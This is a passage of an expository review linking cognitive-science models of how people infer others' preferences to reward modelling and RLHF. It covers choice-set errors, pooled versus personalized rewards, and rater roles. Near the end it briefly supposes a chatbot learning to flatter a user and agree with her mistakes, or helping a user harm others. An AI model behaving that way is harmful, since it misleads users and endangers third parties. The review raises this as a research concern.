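| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the full model does well in all three columns. The movement-based model matches it on beliefs, but the researchers had to fit its weights to the ratings, ten in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

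The correlation for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment comes closer to seven tests of how people infer desires than to 73. The 73 routes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or looking behind the building and coming back. People's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and the model's predictions for individual routes explained almost none of the variation that remained. Baker and colleagues also left out five routes that made no sense for a rational walker, so the fit can't show how people interpret behaviour that looks irrational.

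### Rare toys and the effort of finding them

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people reason about one another in this way from an early age. On their account, even children assume that others choose goals and actions to get the most reward for the least cost:

utility = reward − cost

Someone who crosses a muddy field for an apple probably likes apples more than someone who picks one up from the table beside her. The naive utility calculus is called "naive" because it is everyday psychology, and people may use it without being able to state it.

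Psychologists had tended to explain inferences from the routes people take separately from inferences based on how uncommon their choices are, as with the woman and the box of toys. In *Sensitivity to the Sampling Process Emerges From the Principle of Efficiency*, Jara-Ettinger, Sun and colleagues (2018) argue that a single assumption, that people act efficiently, explains both.

Someone who doesn't care which toy she gets should take whichever is easiest to reach. If the toys are well mixed, that toy will be a frog about as often as it would be in a blind draw. An indifferent but efficient person therefore behaves like someone drawing at random, so an onlooker can notice that five frogs are an unlikely result without having a separate idea of random sampling.

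Suppose someone who wants frogs goes through a box of toys one at a time, in no particular order, and stops when she has five frogs. If K of the N toys are frogs, she will go through 5(N + 1)/(K + 1) toys on average. That is about 24 toys if seven of the 38 are frogs, but only about six if 31 are. An indifferent person would stop after five. She therefore goes through only about one extra toy when frogs are common, but about 19 when they are rare, and in that case she presumably likes frogs a good deal more than ducks.

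*The Naïve Utility Calculus unifies spatial and statistical routes to preference*, a conference paper on this proposal, describes a task in which adults had to combine spatial and statistical information to infer what someone liked. In the 2018 paper, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report that a model based only on efficiency predicted people's judgments better than models with two separate systems for inferring preferences. It did so even when the researchers fitted the two-system models to those same judgments, which should have favored the two-system models.

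This is good evidence that adults don't need a separate rule for rare choices, but it doesn't show how children interpret such choices. A toddler might begin with one ability for interpreting routes and another for interpreting samples, and combine them only later. Also, a rare toy in a small open box takes hardly any more effort to get than a common one. Efficiency could still explain why a child thinks the woman wants frogs, since an indifferent person has no reason to make even a small effort, but it less easily explains why a child would think she likes them very much.

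A further test could vary effort while keeping rarity the same. If the seven frogs lie on top of the 31 ducks, taking five frogs is easiest, and an observer who considers effort should learn little about the person's preference. If the frogs are at the bottom, the same choice should suggest that the person strongly likes frogs. An observer who considers only the proportions in the box would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

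### Ranking 47 choices

In the toy boxes, the most surprising choices also give the strongest evidence of a preference. Jern and colleagues designed an experiment with a wider range of choices to separate the two. They gave 85 undergraduates a set of 47 cards, each showing up to five options and marking the one that somebody had taken, which always included an item called X. About half of the students saw bags of sweets and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. The rest saw sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate X.

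Jern and colleagues used essentially the same softmax model as Lucas and colleagues, with the contents of a bag as its features. Their full Bayesian inference estimates how much the person values X from what she took and left. They compared it with two simpler rules, each of which uses only part of Bayes' rule. The first is based on how probable the choice would be if the person liked X best. The second is based on how surprising the choice is, averaged over all the tastes she might have, and they relate it to the idea of violating random sampling.

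They illustrate the difference with a simplified case where each sweet has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4. Before anyone chooses, the average utility of X is therefore 1.40.

| Bag taken | Bags left | Average utility of X afterwards | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| X | A | 1.51 | 0.50 |
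| X | A, or B | 1.56 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the person gets X whichever bag she takes, so her choice is no evidence of whether she likes X. The surprise rule still ranks this choice equal to the one in the third row, where she took X and left A, because she was equally unlikely to take the exact bag she took in each case.

The table below shows how closely each method matched the students' average rankings (a rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order).

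| Method | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full inference | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Surprise only | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Probability if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |

The full inference is clearly best. Its main error with the sweets is on cards that should reveal nothing about X. Students ranked a card with only one bag below a card on which every bag contained X, perhaps because the single bag made it more obvious that the person had no choice.

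However, the surprise rule is an uncharitable version of Kushnir and colleagues' idea. It measures how unexpected the exact bag was, whereas a child watching Squirrel presumably cares how unexpected it was that he got a disc. If every bag contains X, getting X is certain, and a rule based on the probability of that outcome would correctly give the choice no weight.

Such a rule would still fail if it assumed blind drawing. Suppose one person takes X alone and leaves a bag of four other sweets, while another takes X with three other sweets and leaves a bag holding one. Choosing a bag blindly would give each person a 50% chance of getting X. Yet the students ranked the first choice as the strongest evidence on any of the 47 cards, and the second as the weakest on any card where the choice could reveal something about X. A better rule would measure how unlikely the person was to end up with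 X, averaged over all her possible tastes. Jern and colleagues did not compare this rule with the full inference, so their result counts only against their own version of surprise.

They also tried to predict the rankings from ten surface features, such as the number of sweets the person took and the number of bags she left. They fitted the weights on most of the cards and tested the predictions on five others. The average correlation was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, well below the full inference's. A regression less prone to overfitting reached 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks, the latter close to the full inference's 0.90. For 21 of the 39 students who judged shocks, a single feature predicted the rankings better than the full inference did. Some people may therefore use a shortcut when all the options are unpleasant.

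The form of the softmax rule matters less than the observer's reasoning back from a choice to the tastes that could have produced it. With the sweets, a model that makes the probability of choosing a bag directly proportional to its utility did almost as well (0.96).

### Conflicting clues and repeated choices

The second experiment took up a problem that the psychologist Newtson had left unsolved in 1974. Suppose a student babysits for a professor. His choice is weaker evidence that he wants to please the professor if babysitting would also give him time to study, but stronger evidence if he gave up more attractive alternatives to do it. Newtson could not say what an observer should conclude when both are true.

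Jern and colleagues showed 160 adults pairs of choices between bags of sweets. In the pair where the considerations conflict, Lee takes a bag with X and A, leaving two bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes X alone, leaving two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more sweets, but Rachel's choice is clearer evidence of a liking for X. The full inference slightly favours Rachel as the one who likes X more. With the simplified utilities, the probability that X is worth 2 is about 0.56 for her and 0.54 for Lee. Participants also favoured Rachel (p = .01), and agreed with the direction of the model's predictions for the other seven pairs. With only 20 participants for each pair, the experiment could not show whether their judgements also matched the size of the predicted differences.

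In a third experiment, 30 adults judged whether repeated choices are better evidence of a preference than a single one. They treated Rachel making the same choice again as stronger evidence. This fits a softmax model, in which people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, but don't always choose the one they value most. If they always did, the repeated choice would add no information. The result also agrees with the children's judgments of how much Duckie liked each toy.

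### What most people like

None of these experiments gave participants a reason to expect that people would like one sweet more than another, so the model started with the same prior for every sweet. The prior would also represent how much people generally like each option. Jern and colleagues mention that people tend to like cookies more than eggplant, and an observer who knows this should start with a higher expected utility for cookies.

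Suppose the observer thinks that each food has a utility of 1 or 2, and that the probability of its being 2 is 0.8 for cookies and 0.2 for eggplant. If she sees a man take a cookie instead of eggplant, the probability that he values cookies at 2 rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If she sees another man take eggplant instead of a cookie, the probability that he values eggplant at 2 rises from 0.20 to 0.30. She ends up more confident that the first man likes cookies than that the second likes eggplant, but most of her confidence about cookies comes from what she already believed about people in general.

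An observer who wants to predict what a man will choose should therefore use the posterior, but if she wants to know what is distinctive about him, she should look at how far his choices have moved the posterior from the prior.

Jern and colleagues left it to future work to test whether people use different priors in this way. They suggest that people may base their priors on their own tastes, as toddlers do when they offer crackers to someone who prefers broccoli. They cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, in which people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their judgments of what other voters thought, even when those voters had chosen differently.

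Adults also act on their inferences about other people's tastes. Fawcett and Markson's two-year-olds followed the woman who shared their taste, and *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* found similar behaviour in adults. Participants in a virtual environment could see what others chose, and they tended to copy those whose choices suggested preferences like their own. This is sensible because even a skilled demonstrator is little help to someone who wants something else.

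### When people choose badly

One objection to all these models is that people aren't efficient or consistent. They act on false beliefs, give in to temptation and take routes that benefit no one. The softmax rule allows for mistakes but treats them as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that this can lead to wrong conclusions about preferences when mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit would seem to value smoking highly, and watching her for longer would strengthen that conclusion.

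In reply, they still work backwards from actions, but with a more realistic account of how people choose. Along with a person's utilities, their model infers what she believes, how randomly she acts and how strongly she favours the present. It represents this bias towards the present with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where a larger *k* means more impatience.

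Suppose, with invented numbers and *k* = 1, that Alice values a vegetarian café meal at 10 and a donut at 6, and that her route passes the donut shop two steps before the café. When the shop is four steps away, the donut is worth 6/5 = 1.2 to her and the café meal 10/7, or about 1.4, so she sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 6 and the café meal only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call a person like Alice "naive" because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

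A model that treats every departure from the best route as noise explains neither woman's route well. The richer model can infer that both prefer the café, Alice because she headed there before giving in, and Beth because she went out of her way to reach it. It also puts an upper limit on the strength of Alice's preference, since she would have resisted the donut if she had valued the café far more.

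In one experiment, 120 adults learned that the walker knew which places were open and had previously gone to the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of routes like these. In another, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Someone might walk past one donut shop to reach another because he doesn't know the first is open, or because he likes the second better. The model also gave its highest scores to explanations based on temptation, false beliefs and ordinary preferences.

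In the most direct test, 50 adults saw three walks by the same person, who ended up at a donut shop twice and, after a detour, at the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, and 54% of the participants (27 people) agreed. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority and give a margin of seven percentage points, but that is about one standard error. A 95% margin would be about 14 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. Even so, about half of the participants thought the person preferred the café, although counting visits would favor the donut shop.

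Allowing for biases makes preferences harder to pin down. Given enough freedom, an observer can explain almost any choice as a strong taste, a weak taste with a strong bias, or a mistake about what was available. For example, a woman may take five frogs from the toy box because rare things catch her eye, even if she likes frogs no more than ducks. An observer would need further evidence to rule this out, such as what she does when frogs are common. Evans and colleagues therefore report a probability for each explanation instead of settling on one.

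In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger hypothesize another way that people might interpret inefficient actions, which is to compare them with how efficiently that particular person usually acts. A detour by someone who always wanders would then be weaker evidence of a goal than the same detour by someone who usually walks straight.

### Language models as observers

Researchers have also tested whether large language models infer preferences as people do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared models including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. But when asked to draw inferences from other people's choices, the models gave answers that correlated closely with human answers.

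Liu and colleagues conclude that the models matched people's expectation that others will act rationally, rather than how people actually behave. Agreement with human judges is therefore an imperfect test of whether a person or machine has correctly inferred someone's tastes. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about their own work and call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

The models in that study are now several generations old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced or larger models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. Those results concern how models choose, and a model could choose like a person without being good at inferring what a person likes. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026) connects the two abilities. The frontier models it tested were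 the most sensitive to context, and one explanation it offers is that they infer a user's beliefs and preferences from the context and decide accordingly.

A more demanding test is whether a model can learn one person's tastes and apply them to a new decision. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) compares a model's recommendations with the best options given the decision maker's own preferences. The model learned those preferences reliably in some parts of the task but persistently failed in others. The comparison is useful because a model could often improve its advice to someone with ordinary tastes just by learning what suits most people.

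Another approach, in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), uses a language model to generate hypotheses about what someone prefers and an inverse planning model to weigh them against the person's actions. The test resembles the one with food trucks. Someone who turns away from a Japanese restaurant probably doesn't like Japanese food best, unless the restaurant is closed. The study found that the combined system could infer a person's likely preferences from such actions.

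Language models may also help with guessing what else a person could have chosen, which an onlooker has to do in everyday life. Most of these experiments skip this step, because participants usually see all the toys, trucks or bags. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob sharing a burrito at a food truck. Sharing suggests a close relationship if they could have bought one each, but much less so if the truck was almost out of food. The paper uses language models to generate the alternatives that people are likely to consider in a given situation. For preference inference, these alternatives matter as much as the base rates, because an onlooker who is wrong about what else was in the box will draw the wrong conclusion from the same five frogs.

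Researchers have begun to apply the method of Evans and colleagues to language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models instructions about what to prioritize, then estimated both their preferences and their departures from optimal choice. Estimating both predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on the intended preferences. It also did better than keeping the intended preferences and fitting only the errors, so the models' departures from the instructed priorities weren't just noise. According to the paper, its assumptions about utility and behaviour may partly explain the gap between the inferred preferences and the instructions.

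## Separating shared value from individual taste in learned rewards

An onlooker who sees a woman take five frogs knows who chose them and can look at what she left in the box. Developers who train AI systems on human choices often have less information. They collect comparisons from thousands of people, many of whom make only a few, and usually ignore who made which. They fit a reward model to all the comparisons and train a language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

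### From choices to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method. A person, whom developers call a rater or annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the probability of picking A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

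The Bradley–Terry model is the softmax choice rule with two options. To fit it, developers often take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and adjust the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score leaves every probability the same.

One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of AI responses. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Almost anyone who knew the facts would have done the same, so her choice is poor evidence about her own taste, though it is good evidence about the responses. If both answers had been correct, choosing the one with the caveat might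 have reflected her taste.

The formula has no variable for the rater, so it can't distinguish these cases. It models disagreement between raters as noise around a score they all share. In this way it resembles the simulated child who assumes that everyone has the same utilities.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 70% of people value response A 1 unit more than response B, and the other 30% value B 3 units more than A. The table shows how often each group would pick A.

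| | Share of people | Value of A minus value of B | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 1 | 0.73 |
| Minority | 30% | −3 | 0.05 |
| Average | | −0.2 | 0.53 |

A reward model fitted to everyone's choices has to reproduce the 53%, so it scores A higher than B by ln(0.526 / 0.474), or about 0.10. But B has the higher average utility, since A's utility minus B's averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. A difference of 0.10 would also mean that everyone is nearly indifferent between A and B, when nobody is. Recruiting more raters would only make the estimate of 0.10 more precise.

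The two averages differ because the probability of a choice levels off as the preference for it gets stronger. A preference of 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and a preference of 3 raises it to 0.95, only about twice the increase. Counting choices therefore gives strong preferences less weight than averaging utilities does.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a company uses its customers' comparisons to train a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers are well off and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Most customers gain a little, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford college.

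Average utility is also open to dispute. In the softmax model, a utility difference of 3 only means that someone picks the same response 95% of the time. A careful reader and a careless one might care equally about the answer, but the careful reader would choose more consistently and so appear to care more. If the 30% are just more careful readers, the average of −0.2 is a poor reason to prefer B.

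Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because a few people care far more about one response than anyone cares about the others.

### What else the raters compared

A response's score can also depend on which other responses it is compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if every pair is equally common in the data, a pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response is preferred to each of the others.

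Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that they always choose accordingly. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time but beats C every time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average. The reward model will score B above A, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developers had left C out of the data, A would have come first.

Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters have long had the same incentive under the Borda count. Squirrel had no reason to take discs he didn't like to influence the children, but raters may know that their answers will shape a product.

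### Splitting a preference in two

We can split each rater's preference into a shared part and a personal deviation, as the mixed multinomial logit does for utilities. As with Squirrel, we can infer only the sum from one rater's choices. If a majority member's preference is 1, the shared part could be −0.2 and her deviation 1.2, or the shared part could be 1 and her deviation 0.

If we observe several people and record who made each choice, we can learn how much their preferences vary. To split those preferences into a shared part and individual deviations, we still need an assumption about the deviations. Statisticians usually assume that the deviations average zero, which makes the shared part −0.2 and the deviations 1.2 and −2.8. If we instead define the shared part as the most common taste, it is 1 and the deviations are 0 and −4. Both versions predict the same choices, but the shared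 part favours B in the first and A in the second.

Neither version measures what is good for people. If most raters wrongly believed that Zuma was still president, the shared part of the reward would be higher for the wrong answer.

### Asking the same person twice

Suppose half the raters pick A and half pick B. They may all be unsure, they may form two camps with firm and opposite tastes, or they may have no preference and be choosing only because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same raters again shows how much of the disagreement lasts, and letting them decline to choose shows how many have no preference.

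In the 70/30 example, two different raters would disagree about 50% of the time, while one rater asked twice would contradict herself only about 30% of the time. If everyone had the fitted preference of 0.10, both figures would be about 50%, so the gap between 50% and 30% is evidence of lasting differences between people. This assumes that a rater makes a fresh judgment each time, because someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it.

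Recovering the average utility takes more repetition. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If someone picks A *W* times out of *n* comparisons of the same pair, one of their methods estimates her preference for A as

H(W) − H(n − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

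With one comparison each, this is just a vote count, which favours A in the 70/30 example. On average, it still favours A by about 0.01 after seven comparisons each and first favours B at eight. With more comparisons, it approaches the true value of −0.2.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility. This is encouraging in theory, but existing datasets contain far too few repeats. They cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where people compare AI models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and those votes may not concern the same task.

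Collecting choices from more people can't make up for a lack of repeated choices from each person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs an extreme case, a population whose pooled choices look like those of indifferent people even though one response has the highest average reward. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices also can't reveal correlations between the utilities of different options, such as whether people who like one option tend to like another, and recommends asking people to pick the best of three.

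### Getting the options wrong

Observers can also misjudge a person's preference if they are wrong about what the person could have chosen, as when an onlooker doesn't realize that Squirrel's box held only discs.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its softmax denominator includes a packet she never considered.

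Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which options a person has. They simulated a person who demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava. A simulated robot inferred from the route how much she minded lava and delay, then planned its own route. The researchers varied which routes she could demonstrate and which ones the robot assumed she could. The table shows the robot's average loss compared with a robot that knew her real options. Each row covers 24 cases.

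| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best one? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options did little harm. The last average comes mostly from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7, and it is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero.

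The robot sometimes inferred the opposite of what the person wanted because it was wrong about which options the person had. For example, suppose a woman can see only a scratched toy frog and a broken toy duck, and takes the frog. An onlooker who mistakenly believes she turned down a new frog and a new duck would think she chose the worst toy, and conclude that she likes scratches.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming the wrong mixture. The peanut example shows that assuming too many can also mislead, so it is better to record the real options where possible.

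This problem can also affect comparisons of two responses. The developers know which responses they showed, but a rater may skim the longer one or miss an error in it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate how much a rater values the responses from how closely she attended to them and which one she picks by default. More comparisons of the same kind don't help. Everyday use of a chatbot is even harder to interpret. When someone accepts the only answer she sees, her choice reveals little about her preferences, just as Squirrel's choice of discs from a box full of discs does.

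### Reward models that represent disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. One version estimates the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each response, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility levels. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices.

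The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The reward models had no information about which question a rater had answered. The researchers then checked how often each model gave the higher score to a harmful response when the prompt was a "jailbreak", one designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

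| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, judged by its low estimates | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers ranked responses cautiously, using a utility near the bottom of each response's range. The method also detected when the training data mixed two kinds of rating. In the version with normal distributions, the responses themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in utility when the researchers trained on each kind separately, but 53% when they combined them.

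The missing information in this test was the question raters had answered, so the result isn't direct evidence about taste. A developer also can't tell from a distribution which users like a response. Even the distribution's width is uncertain, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows. The paper's solution is to also ask whether a response clears each of two fixed standards. For example, if 84% of people put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, a normal distribution must have a mean and standard deviation of 1.

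Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) fitted rewards to individual users in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder summarizes several of a user's choices as a probability distribution over a set of hidden numbers, and the reward model uses those numbers to score each response. Training favours summaries that predict the user's other choices but penalizes those that differ greatly from a prior shared by all users.

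The table shows how often three reward models built on GPT-2, a small early language model, correctly predicted simulated users' choices. In the pet data, two users agreed on the best and worst animals but disagreed about the two in between. In the other columns, each user cared about a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| | Pets, disagreements only | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user |
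|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| Distributional | 71% | 50% | 53% |
| Variational | 100% | 75% | 61% |

These tests are designed to be difficult for the pooled model. Poddar and colleagues removed responses on which all the users agreed or were undecided, so no single score could be right for both users in the two-user data. The results show that a few choices can reveal which simulated user is choosing. But real users don't fall into two or four types, and much of what they want from an answer is the same.

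### Testing personalized models in 2026

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate personal taste in *Personalized RewardBench*, using 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came with a list of what one user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one response that met these wishes and one that avoided them. Human judges rated both responses highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's criteria, the responses that met the wishes scored about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

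The table shows how often some of the reward models picked the response that suited the user. PAL and SynthesizeMe are two other methods for personalizing rewards.

| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 59% | 58% | 61% |
| Variational | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| PAL | 49% | 49% | 51% |

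Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the models tested, at 76%, which Ma and colleagues describe as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization. But it was given no information about the user, so it could beat chance only because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. The judges also rated the preferred responses slightly more helpful (about 4.9 against 4.4), so the pairs differ in helpfulness as well as taste. A model given information about a user's tastes should have to beat 76%, not 50%, to show that the information helped.

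The low scores of the personalized models are weak evidence against them. Some of these methods learn from several choices by the same person, but the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. They also found that general reward models became less accurate when given a user's raw history. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted from the answer.

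A simpler form of personalization corrects for how raters use a scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, took 1,394 PRISM raters who had scored responses from 0 to 100 and fitted a line for each, relating the reward model's score to the rater's. Since a line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, Raj pulled its slope and its baseline towards the population average:

estimate = w × rater's own value + (1 − w) × population value, with w = τ² / (τ² + V)

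Here τ² measures how much raters truly differ, and V is the error variance of the rater's own value. If the two are equal, the estimate lies halfway. As a rater scores more responses, V shrinks and the estimate gives more weight to her own ratings.

The typical error on ratings held back from the fitting was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with Raj's compromise. The method illustrates well how to start from what people share, but it reveals little about taste, because stretching or shifting a rater's scale doesn't change which response she ranks higher. Most of the gain came from learning raters' baselines, and that part remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores.

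### What the toy boxes suggest

*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* makes the closest published link between the two fields. It connects Bayesian models of preference inference, including those of Lucas and colleagues and Jern and colleagues, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. It also gives each agent its own utility function and cites Fawcett and Markson's study of two-year-olds. Freedman and colleagues cite Evans and colleagues on biased choosers. The suggestions below go beyond these links and are inferences from the child studies, though work on reward models independently supports some of them.

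Developers should record which options a person could have chosen, because choosing the same five toys can be strong evidence of a preference or no evidence at all, depending on what else was available. For a chatbot, that means storing the responses a user rejected and noting when she saw only one response. It would also help to know whether she read all the responses she was shown.

Developers should also record who made each choice. In the 70/30 example, suppose a developer knows the two groups' sizes and tastes but not which group a new user belongs to. If everyone gets the same response, it should be B, which has the higher average utility. If the developer instead watches each user choose once and then gives her the kind of response she picked, average utility rises by about 0.47. Knowing everyone's group would raise it by 0.70, so recording one choice per person provides about two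 thirds of the possible gain. The developer would first need repeated choices from some users to learn that the groups exist.

Demographic labels are a poor substitute for this record. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics, and only gender reliably predicted anything about how raters used the scale, explaining about 2% of the variation in their baselines. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly found that raters' characteristics hardly predicted how inconsistent they were. Preschoolers sometimes extended one squirrel's liking to other squirrels but not to bears. A reward model might also do well to borrow from similar people, but it should use their choices to find them.

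A new user's first choices should revise a shared prior instead of replacing it. In the same example, the probability that she belongs to the minority starts at 0.30. It rises to 0.60 if she picks B once, 0.84 after two such picks and 0.95 after three. If her first choice is A, it falls to 0.03. A system that starts from a shared prior behaves rather like Ma and Xu's two-year-olds, who offered the interesting toy until an adult's choices gave them reason not to.

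Some choices reveal more about a person than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) compares two decisions about whether to quarantine a traveller. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about the person making it. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision shows how the person weighs freedom against public health. To learn a user's taste, a developer should ask about responses on which reasonable people differ. Poddar and colleagues did this in simulated robot tasks by picking the questions whose answers would reveal most about the user, and needed only half as many questions.

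When one rater makes a surprising choice, other raters' choices can help explain it. Suppose most raters usually prefer longer answers, but one rater picks the shorter of two. She may like brevity, or she may have spotted an error in the longer answer. If raters who usually like long answers also pick the short one, the error is the better explanation. If she keeps choosing short answers to other questions and they don't, her choice probably reflects her taste. Developers can test this only if several raters judge the same pair and each rater judges many pairs.

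### Choosing on someone else's instructions

Squirrel picks a toy and then plays with it, whereas a rater is usually paid to follow written instructions and pick a response to a stranger's question. Her choice may therefore reflect how she understood the task rather than what she would like to read.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide on the public's behalf.

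How a developer should handle disagreement among raters depends on the raters' role. A rater's personal deviation is an error to remove if raters stand in for the designers, but it is part of what the developer wanted to learn if they represent the public. The developer can't decide which part of a reward to use just by splitting it into shared and personal parts.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, belongs largely to the first kind. As Coyne describes it, the researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered their questions and said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened applicants by how often they agreed with the researchers, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Selecting raters this way removes some of the variation in taste before anyone fits a model, so agreement among these raters is poor evidence that the public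 agrees.

Researchers at Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne argues that vague instructions also cause problems, because some raters will apply company policy, others their own values and others what they take to be community standards. A model that treats each rater separately might then mistake different readings of the instructions for differences in taste. Similarly, if someone had told Squirrel to collect discs in the toy-box task, choosing them might not show that Squirrel preferred them.

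Choices people make for themselves, such as which of two answers to keep, avoid part of this problem, but they bring back the uncertainty about which other options the person considered.

### When a taste should not decide

Knowing what a user likes doesn't settle what an AI system should give her. A user who enjoys being told she is right will tend to pick flattering answers. A personalized reward model could learn this preference correctly, and a chatbot trained with it could learn to agree with her mistakes. Another user might consistently choose answers that help him harm other people. In both cases the system has inferred the user's taste correctly, but acting on it is a problem. A smoker who wants to quit is a further difficulty, because her choices conflict with what she wants on reflection.

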